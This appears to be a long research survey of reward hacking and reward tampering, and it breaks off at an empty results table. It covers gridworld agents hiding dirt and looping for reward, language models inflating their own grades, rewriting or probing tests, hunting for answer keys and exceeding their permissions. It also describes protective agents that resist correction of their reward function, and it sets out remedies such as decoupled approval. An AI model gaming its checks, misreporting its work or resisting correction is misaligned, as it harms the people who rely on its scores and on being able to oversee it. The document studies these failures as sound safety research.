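The button in Metoyer's experiments reset a reward that the agent computed for itself. Trained agents have also exploited flaws in how their task reward was measured. Some found behaviour that the sensor and scoring program scored too highly, without altering either. Others changed the program's input or what a human judge saw, and some language models changed the program itself. The simpler agents mostly found the flaw by chance and repeated the behaviour because it earned reward, whereas recent language models sometimes look for a flaw deliberately.

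### A rug over the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small simulated version of the cleaning robot's problem. A five-by-five grid holds four spots of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover the dirt in its square with a rug. It can carry one load of dirt at a time and empties it by vacuuming at the bin. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the agent earns a point whenever the count rises by one. The bin's square never counts, so the count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward, which the agent never receives, is one point for each load delivered to the bin.

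Covering a spot and vacuuming it up both raise the count by one. Delivering the dirt doesn't raise it, but lets the agent pick up more. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts for 40 steps each. The policy that always covered dirt finished with an average sensor count of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The policy that always delivered dirt finished with nearly the same count, 23.9, but a true reward of 3.6.

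Osei then trained a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network, for 500 episodes on one fixed layout. A small extra reward for approaching the dirt, or the bin when carrying a load, sped up learning without changing which policy was best. The trained agent covered two spots and delivered nothing. It finished with a count of 23 and a true reward of zero. The count implies that a third spot had disappeared from view, presumably because the agent had picked it up and was still carrying it, although Osei's tally for the same run lists only two.

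Chance and reinforcement are enough to explain this. At the start of training every action was random, so an agent standing on dirt covered it one time in six. If the bin is three squares away in a straight line, the shortest delivery is to vacuum, move three times and vacuum again. Random choice produces that sequence once in 6⁵ = 7,776 tries. Under Osei's schedule, the agent took only about 6,700 random actions during all of training.

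The agent exploited the channel without altering it, since the sensor had always counted a rug as clean floor. The case is borderline, because a rug over the dirt and a cloth over the lens both hide dirt from the sensor. But the cloth hides every spot, including any that appear later, while the rug hides one spot and leaves the rest of the count correct.

### Loops and shortcuts in text gridworlds

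In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text so that language models could act in them. In the Boat Race world, an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but its designers want it to complete laps, which a hidden score measures.

The researchers trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models' observed reward and hidden score were both near the minimum. During training, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. The observed reward of the two largest models settled at about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned roughly 45 to 50 on either measure.

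In a second world, Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The penalty lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The larger model was better at the task, but it still took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and the gap between the two scores stayed at about 15 points.

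Neither exploit altered the channel. The arrow tiles gave reward as designed, and the supervisor was absent for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Larger models sometimes behaved the same way without any training on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was given no description of the goal, fell into a loop between two squares of Boat Race, noted in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, and continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also had no description of the goal, but it worked out the circuit and completed laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9 with no stated goal to 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Some of its poor performance therefore came from not knowing the task rather than from knowing the task and preferring the reward.

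### Blocking the view

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a toy world in which an agent could earn more reward by obstructing a camera. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes an implementation. A robot on a five-by-seven grid can push six blocks, and its designers want exactly one of them in a hole. Each block that drops into the hole earns 1 point with probability 0.8. A camera watches the bottom row, which leads to the hole, and ends the simulation after the first delivery unless another block obstructs its view. A robot that first leaves a block in that row can therefore keep delivering others and earning points.

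The learner was again a deep Q-network. Its actions were all random at first, and the random share halved each time the number of turns grew tenfold. Within 3,000 actions it seemed to learn to push a block into the hole, and by 30,000 it seemed to learn to push a block into the bottom row first. According to the page, it is hard to tell what the network had learned. A block in the bottom row might have been on its way to the hole, and the page doesn't include the number of blocks delivered per episode. The experiment makes it plausible that an agent can find the trick by trial and error, but it is weak evidence that this one did.

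Parking the block would count as input tampering because the camera would still work but would no longer show what its designers relied on it to show. According to the page, even a learner with only a simple table of values and no model of the world could discover this if it tried the strategy often enough during random exploration.

Dharna and colleagues recount a better-known case from early work on learning from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand moved at random at first. Periodically, a person chose which of two short clips looked closer to success, and a program learned a reward function from these choices. The person saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding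 visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

The hand learned this position through reinforcement, and nothing in the account suggests that it had any idea of a person watching. But it affected the channel more than a parked block would, because each mistaken choice by the person also trained the reward function that scored the hand, and so the reward function learned the same mistake.

Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that scored well by making its character hallucinate. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers set an agent the task of finding a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The scoring program recorded success in 40% of attempts, far more than for earlier methods, but the agent had never left the first level. It had learned to hunt and eat a particular monster that causes hallucinations, which make every creature on the screen keep changing its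 appearance at random. Sooner or later a nearby creature looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success because it checked only the symbol on the screen. The agent had corrupted the display the program relied on without changing the program itself.

Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models in a world built around this kind of tampering. In Tomato Watering, the agent has plants to water, but it can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered:

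| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the bucket. They didn't train any model in this world, and their prompts described the grid and the actions but not the goal or the reward. An agent that understood the bucket and wanted reward should have come much closer to 55. The models may have used the bucket only briefly, or by accident. A high tampering score can be accidental, just as a high safety score can. In another of these worlds, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an excellent safety score for not resisting shutdown only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

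Language models increasingly act as judges too, and other models can mislead them. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES, in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with as many combinations of skills as possible. When the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments that listed skills its puzzles didn't need, and the labelling model copied them into its labels. The archive filled up with simple puzzles whose labels overstated the skills they required. The researchers corrected this by showing the labelling model only the code.

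### Models that grade themselves

The opportunity is greatest when one model both does the work and grades it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. They compared three conditions:

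- In the control condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

A reward maximiser in the selfgrade condition would always cheat, as a short proof shows. Suppose that one action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and that honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that works honestly for one step can collect at most 1 at each later step, and an agent that cheats straight away can collect the same. The honest agent therefore gains nothing later and loses at least 1 − r on the present step, however much it discounts later rewards. If honest work earns 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8 with each honest step.

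The models could learn to inflate their own grades without reasoning about it, because their learning algorithm reinforced any output whose reward exceeded a running average. If the average was 0.6 and a model happened to give its answer 0.9, the algorithm made both the answer and the high grade more likely, however bad the answer was. Ordinary variation in the grades provided enough exploration for this to happen.

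On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades exceeded accuracy by 0.92 on average in the selfgrade condition and by 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflation earned nothing, so more than half of the inflation was present without the incentive. A fair grade can look inflated on this task because the accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score if it uses different words.

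The other tasks give cleaner evidence. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition and near zero or negative in the honest one. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right, so learning to cheat did not always stop a model from learning the task.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, a common name for an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal. The program that turned grades into rewards never changed, so this is input tampering. It is a very simple kind, because the designers let the agent write the input. Metoyer cites an earlier study from 2024 in which Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward.

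### Models that read or rewrite their tests

When a language model writes software, its score usually comes from automatic tests. The model often works on the same computer as the tests and may be able to read or change them. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark designed to make cheating easy in this setting. An agent can game the tests by writing a program that contains the expected answers, or alter the scorer by editing the test files. *EvilGenie* reports explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.

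Models have also learned to alter a scorer during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models replaced the tests that checked their code with ones that always passed. This is reward-function tampering in the full sense, because the program that computed the reward no longer measured whether the code worked. The researchers gave the models access to the test program to study the behaviour, and they note that denying access is generally simpler than correcting the model afterwards. The result shows that training can reinforce tampering when models can alter the scorer, but not how often commercial training gives them that access.

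Evaluators have recorded similar behaviour in released models that nobody had set up to cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reports that several developers' models exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task to get impossibly high scores. The models seemed to know that users wouldn't want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's cheating rates for several versions of one prompt. The rate was 80% with the original wording, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only the methods the designer probably intended. None of these requests came close to stopping the cheating. The differences between the rates may mean little, since all four are multiples of five, which suggests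 small samples.

A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

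In one of METR's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. This comes closer to a planned experiment on the reward channel than anything the gridworld agents did. The model could use what it learned in its final answer, just as the robot that briefly covers its lens to see what the counting program reports can use the result later. The model's probing did not change the tests, but passing them no longer showed that it could do the task.

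Rogero lists other cases from 2026 in which models sought the answers and left the scorer alone:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model recreates a program without seeing its source code.
- In a test of web research, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented 2 successful and 16 failed attempts.
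- The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution.
- In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

*Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a subtler way to game a scorer. The model had to speed up some software, and it moved the work outside the part that the scorer timed, so the timer was still accurate but no longer measured the relevant work.

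These cases also bear on Turner's objection that training may not produce agents that want reward. Rogero describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users wanted and what its grader preferred. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training progressed. This is hard to reconcile with the opinion, included in Turner's 2025 essay, that o3 just wants to solve the task. It doesn't quite settle the matter, because a model that regards the grader's standard as the definition of the task would behave the same way.

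There is much less evidence for the larger claim that such agents will seize power to protect their reward. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the most capable internal models of four companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

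### Whether less exploration would have helped

If Osei's agent had explored less, it would probably have become less likely to find the intended solution while still finding the exploit, because a delivery takes several actions and the rug takes only one.

Osei's attempted remedy supports this. It penalized the agent for covering dirt or finishing with an undelivered load, and it drew half of every training batch from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. The agent then covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the recordings, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the original agent's even though the penalty remained. The agent needed another way to learn about the honest route because its own random actions weren't enough.

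However, the original agent would still have chosen the rugs if it had explored more thoroughly. Under the sensor's reward, delivering four loads earns no more than covering four spots, and it takes longer.

In Boat Race, by contrast, completing laps earns about twice as much observed reward as stepping back and forth. The models kept stepping back and forth because they found that behaviour at once and never happened to complete a lap, so the training algorithm had nothing better to reinforce. Better exploration could therefore, in principle, have replaced the exploit with the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao tried an entropy bonus, a standard method that rewards a model for keeping its choices varied. A small bonus changed nothing, and one ten times as large made the models produce incoherent text. The researchers suggest that varying individual words is a poor substitute for committing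 to a different route over many steps.

They also blame insufficient exploration for the result in Absent Supervisor. A prompt that encouraged the model to consider unexplored regions delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. A longer record of past moves and a training method that gave credit for individual steps didn't prevent it either. But as Metoyer points out, the shortcut earns more of the reward that training optimises. Even if the model had discovered the safe route, training would have favoured the shortcut when the supervisor was away, so the reward is the main cause of the result.

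In NetHack, better exploration exposed the flaw in the scoring program. Earlier algorithms had used the same program without triggering it. The agent that triggered it also received a reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, and its designers suspected that this reward led it to rarer parts of the game. An agent that explored less would not have triggered the flaw, but earlier agents of that kind also often failed to reach the Oracle.

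### What a model already knows

A model that already knows about a flaw in its scorer hardly needs to explore to find it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two language models with a prompt that included a sentence about a loophole in the program checking their answers. The models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of cases. When the researchers removed that sentence after training, the models almost never used the loophole, although it was still there.

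Large models have read a great deal about software tests and how they fail, so they may know of loopholes even though few designers would describe one in a prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that models may have had the chance to learn how to exploit such loopholes during training. Rogero cites a benchmark in which the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Limiting random exploration would do little to stop a model that can find a flaw by reasoning and try it once. Models can also vary their own exploration to influence what training teaches them, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* (2026) investigates.

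Rogero compares several benchmarks and finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. On two of them, cheating generally rises with capability, though each has one model family as an exception, while on a third it falls. Task difficulty also seems to matter, since models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Anthropic nevertheless says that such behaviour becomes harder to reduce in reinforcement learning as models advance.

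Prior knowledge can also keep an agent from learning an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a system that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, first by imitating videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining certain items. A glitch in the game's menus can make an item appear in the player's inventory when the player hasn't made it, and the reward function counted these items too. An agent that had imitated a broad range of videos learned to exploit the glitch during reinforcement learning, but one that had also trained on the first few minutes of play, when people make their basic tools, did not.

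The researchers attribute this to the second agent already knowing how to make the real items. A phantom crafting table earns an immediate reward, but the agent can't use it to make a pickaxe, and without a pickaxe it misses the larger rewards for mining. An agent that has learned the later steps therefore loses reward by faking the first one. The cleaning robot isn't corrected in this way because none of its later rewards depends on the floor actually being clean.

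## Objectives and feedback that make tampering unprofitable

Designers could put the cleaning robot's lens out of its reach, but in their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. They look for objectives under which the robot can still tamper with its lens and counting program but gains nothing by doing so. Other researchers have changed the feedback so that an action can't raise its own score. These proposals remove the motive to tamper, so they do little to prevent accidents, such as the robot flinging a cloth over its lens unintentionally.

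### Scoring the future with today's reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans at step k tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

over all later steps t, where S_t is again the state of the world and Θ_t the reward function in force at that step. If the agent can change Θ_t, it can raise the sum without improving the state. Current-reward optimisation changes one subscript:

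Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

The agent still predicts future states, but it scores all of them with the reward function it has while planning. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

Suppose the robot can rewrite its counting program to report zero spots. Under the ordinary sum, rewriting is its best action. Under the new sum, today's program scores the floor the robot predicts. If the robot rewrites the program, the floor keeps its eight spots and the score over ten steps is −80, compared with −28 for cleaning. The robot would score higher if today's program already reported zero, but its next action comes too late to change that.

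If its reward function changes halfway through, an agent like this may undo its own work, pushing rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. How well people can correct the agent depends on how it plans for such reversals.

Suppose the robot's program ignores marks under the table, and the owner plans to fix this at noon. Under the current program, an afternoon on the open floor is worth 10 points more than an afternoon under the table. A protective robot predicts that the fix will change its goal and send it under the table, so it would give up as much as 10 points to keep the owner away from the program. An indifferent robot plans as though it will follow the current program all afternoon, whatever the owner does. It sees no benefit in locking the door, which takes time, so it lets the owner in. Its forecast is wrong, since it will go under the table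 after noon, but the designers intended that error.

The two versions reach very different outcomes in the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the program starts by rewarding the wrong objects. Protecting a faulty reward function like this one can do more harm than rewriting it. The protective agent walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and brings both rocks. With one diamond and two rocks, its intended reward is −2 per step, worse than the −1 that the ordinary maximiser gets by flipping a parameter and bringing everything.

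The indifferent agent heads for the rocks, and its shortest path out of the corner crosses the user's tile. The user corrects the parameters, and the agent brings the diamond, for an intended reward of 1. This success depends partly on where the user stands. The agent has no motive to avoid or seek correction, so if the user had been a few tiles off its route, it would have kept gathering rocks.

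Everitt and colleagues say the better version depends on whether designers worry more about accidents to the reward function or about being able to change it. Designers may also get one version without choosing it. Earlier analyses suggest that some forms of SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes, are naturally protective, while Q-learning, which assumes the best action at every later step, may be naturally indifferent.

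### What happened in training, and what can go wrong

In their post on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues compared a current-reward agent with a standard learner in the version of this world where agents can change the rules by pushing words. The current-reward agent learned to forecast separately how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and at each step it chose its action using the forecast that matched the current rule. The standard learner soon began to push the reward word and then collect rocks. It earned more observed reward than the current-reward agent but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

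The method requires that the agent can find out what the reward function would give in situations that haven't happened. This is easy when the function is a program and hard when a person hands out rewards one at a time.

It also requires the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption seems to me the most likely to fail around people, because they inspect a machine's settings and respond to them. If the owner lends the storeroom key only to robots with a certain setting, even an indifferent robot has a reason to change the setting. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that alters its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. For a protective agent, we must also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to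 learn from the user's reaction.

Exploration can still do damage. In the training world, an accidental push of the reward word switches the agent's goal from diamonds to rocks. An indifferent agent then has no reason to push the word back, because nothing is wrong under the new rule. A protective agent would be more careful to avoid the accident, but if it happened anyway, the agent would defend the damaged rule against anyone who tried to repair it.

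Current-reward optimisation doesn't solve the cloth problem either. If the program scores pictures, the robot predicts a black picture, applies the current program to it and expects a reward of 0. To fix this, the robot's designers have to change what the program scores.

### Rewarding beliefs about the floor

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed that an agent compute its reward from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. For example, Hibbard uses a mental model to judge that the dogs, out of sight and presumably resting in the kitchen, are reasonably happy. Anyone who cares about the dogs in this way has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

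The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It then averages the reward over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

If the robot covers its lens with a cloth when there are eight spots of dirt, a good model still contains eight spots, so the reward stays at −8. The robot gains nothing and is worse off, because it can no longer see where new dirt lands.

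Hibbard works this out for a small world with a switch that the agent can observe. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it predicts the next position correctly. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the remaining one, which gives

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

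per step. An agent that keeps its delusion box on, and so sees only what it has chosen to see, is right half the time and gets 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off.

But the agent may well have used the box while it was learning. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, it sees the switch in its old position again. Something other than the observation must have stored that position, so the agent's model comes to treat the switch as separate from the observation of it. Similarly, a robot that lifts the cloth and finds the same eight spots gets evidence that dirt and pictures of dirt are different things, whereas the agent that wanted observed reward discovered a way to cheat from its trial with the cloth. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise allows that an agent may experiment with the delusion box to learn how it works.

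Hibbard acknowledges that the argument rests on two examples. It also weakens in a deterministic world. Once an agent can predict such a world perfectly, it loses nothing by blocking its sensors, so its reward no longer gives it a reason to keep them clear.

### Finding "clean" in the agent's model

Designers have to write the reward function before the agent has learned its model, so they can supply only a description, such as "John Smith is healthy". The agent must then find the part of its model that fits, and there may be no such part or several. Hibbard expects the method to work for machines in the physical world, where designers know enough to write good descriptions, but not in arbitrary environments.

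Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. I think this overlooks the harder case. A robot's model can be accurate enough to run an office while the description "clean floor" matches the wrong part of it, such as how the floor looks to the camera. That robot would avoid the simpler failures but still cover its lens to keep dirt out of view.

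In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input. The belief state summarises the parts of the agent's history that help it predict what comes next, and may be an explicit list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. If the reward function evaluates some belief states incorrectly, the agent can get undeserved reward by entering them.

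Further learning can change what the numbers in a belief state mean. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) means that the floor is clean with probability 0.9 and dirty with probability 0.1, and the reward is the first number. After more training, the network may store the same belief in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). The reward then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the floor nor the robot's belief about it has changed. From then on, the robot gets more reward when it believes the floor is dirty, and it can make itself believe that by spilling something.

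The two ways of planning for a change of goal, protective and indifferent, also apply here. A protective agent has a reason to preserve its present predictive model, even if it learns less as a result, unless it can update the reward function to match. An indifferent agent has no reason to interfere with its own learning, so someone else has to update the reward function as the model changes. Everitt and colleagues show that an indifferent agent also has no motive to tamper with its predictive model if the reward function stays fixed and the model is private to the agent.

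A belief state also need not record facts that never affect what the agent will observe. In the grid with the fake diamonds, the agent can always clear its view by adding a fifth fake, so it is useful for its model to keep track of the real ones. If a random movement permanently covered the robot's only lens with paint, no later picture would depend on the floor. The robot might want an accurate belief about the dirt but have no way to form one. A cloth over the lens would do less harm, because the robot would have a reason to remove it.

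Researchers have not settled how readable belief states are in large models. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* guarantees an agent's caring behaviour only if raw input affects its decisions solely through a description of the roles involved. The model must first work out who needs what and how an action would affect them. The paper leaves open whether a large model forms such a description internally.

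Designers could avoid belief states by basing reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, then a history-based function exists that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid with the fake diamonds, this function would reward the agent for moving one step up, then one step right, and then stopping. The proof is correct but has little practical use, since anyone who can write that function could simply program the moves. A more useful function would detect that the picture went black just after the robot reached for a cloth, which would require encoding some knowledge of cloths. A history-based function also cannot punish an agent that has already replaced that function. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based or belief-based rewards with current-reward optimisation.

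### When one state can report on another

All of these objectives assume that the agent already has a usable reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* formalizes the harder problem of learning the true reward from signals that may be false. The agent doesn't know the corruption function, which turns each state's true reward into the observed one. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew everything from the start.

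Without assumptions that limit the possible true reward functions and corruption functions, an agent cannot learn which rewards are true, and the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, a robot may get full reward in the shower because its sensor has short-circuited. But if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could be the false one, and the robot could not determine from any amount of experience which one is.

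Everitt and colleagues then assume that at most q states are corrupt. Even with this limit, and in worlds without traps, the Bayesian agents described earlier, which try to correct for corruption, can have an average regret as high as 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states. With ten states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. Such an agent settles on the observed reward value that seems the best sign of high true reward and goes to a state that shows it, but that state may be corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence from other states that a reading is falsely high.

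Decoupled feedback provides that evidence. While the agent is in one state, it receives a report about the reward of another. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one of them corrupts the reports it receives there:

| Feedback | Received in the kitchen | Received in the shower | True rewards still possible (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
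| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

A single corrupt room could explain either wrong answer under ordinary feedback, whereas any answer other than (0, 1) under decoupled feedback would mean that both rooms were corrupt.

If the reports from the two rooms differed about the shower, the robot would know that one room was corrupt but not which. It would need a report from a third room to break the tie. More generally, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it gets a report on that state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be false, so the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero over time.

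They judge common kinds of feedback by this standard. Stories about good and bad conduct can teach the robot about almost any situation, almost wherever it is, and a supervisor can give careful evaluations after the robot has returned to a safe laboratory. Watching what people do is less reliable, because it mostly reveals the value of states within easy reach. In one example, a robot always seems to see a person choosing to stay in a certain state. Either the person likes it there, or the robot's vision is faulty in that state and the person is trying to leave. The robot would see the same movements in both cases. If it considers faulty vision less likely, it stays in that state for good, and if it is wrong, it incurs the maximum regret.

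The limit on corrupt states is the assumption I trust least. It is reasonable for a short circuit that happens only in the shower, but a cloth over the lens travels with the robot and could spoil every report that arrives through the camera. If each position of the robot counts as two states, one with a clear lens and one with a covered lens, then half of all states are corrupt. A majority vote would need reports from more states than exist, so only a state known to be safe could help. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This holds if a random action puts a cloth on the lens, because another action can take it off, but it fails if a random remark permanently changes the owner's standard.

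### Choosing at random among good-looking states

If nobody can supply decoupled feedback, a quantilising agent can still limit its losses. It visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there, instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and high true rewards are common, a suitable threshold keeps the agent's average regret below about 0.06. If up to one state in 25 is corrupt, the bound rises to 0.36.

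Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles 0.1, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps:

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which favours better-looking actions | 0.657 | 0.111 |
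| Quantilising, three thresholds | 0.915 to 0.926 | 0.666 to 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent's random actions didn't help, because it kept returning to the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did far better on average, but their true reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32 or more. Such an agent settles on one tile, so an unlucky choice leaves it with little or no true reward. The method also works only if there are more ways to get high reward legitimately than by tampering, which is doubtful for a robot that could cover its lens with many different objects in the office.

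### A reward stored in two blocks

In the corrupt-reward model, designers must assume what an agent can corrupt. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated 3D world in which corruption follows from the physics. The agent moves around and collects apples, and the system stores its reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object, so the reward is not secure from tampering.

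At each step, the system writes a new reward by moving one of two blocks, the offset block. If the agent pushes the offset block, only the next reading is wrong. If it pushes the other block, the base block, every later reading is off by the same amount. The researchers can compare the number the system wrote with the number the agent read, and they measure success separately by the apples. They don't claim they can tell deliberate tampering from a careless bump, and they recommend comparing each agent with a suitable baseline.

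Kumar and colleagues intended REALab as a first test, in which failure is a strong warning. Success proves little, because their agents could collect apples without ever noticing the blocks. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. A real assistant is less likely to overlook its reward channel, because it has to talk to the person who rates it.

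### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a two-part remedy in the companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. One part is to train the agent on approval, a score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. Since the score already covers the future, the agent only tries to maximise the next score and has no reason to set up later opportunities for tampering.

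The other part is decoupling. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score. The agent could instead describe each action and wait for a score before acting, so that the action couldn't affect its own score, but this would be very slow.

A two-action world from the paper shows why this works. The correct score is 1 for the useful action and 0 for the tampering action, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for useful work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, the extra 10 points arrive on half of all steps, whichever action it asks about. This adds 5 to both averages, so useful work scores 6 and tampering scores 5. If the agent tampers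 on nine steps out of ten, the averages are 10 and 9, and useful work is still ahead by 1.

The same reasoning covers policy-gradient methods. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its deserved score, c the corruption caused by the action actually taken, and ∇ log π(k) the change to the network that makes k more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

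The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so they cannot all rise together. On average, the corruption therefore has no effect on what the agent learns.

Q-learning needs a correction to get the same result. When the agent favours tampering, it tampers more and asks about tampering more, so high scores coincide with those questions without being caused by them. Giving more weight to answers about rarely chosen actions removes this bias. In 100 runs of the two-action world, the corrected algorithm preferred useful work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. The decoupled algorithm without the correction did so in 15 runs, and Q-learning without decoupling did so in none.

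### Results with the blocks

The main REALab test was a task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. To produce the approval scores, Uesato and colleagues used the value estimates of an agent that had already learned the task with a secure reward. These estimates took no account of tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the written and observed numbers ever differed by more than 10:

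| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
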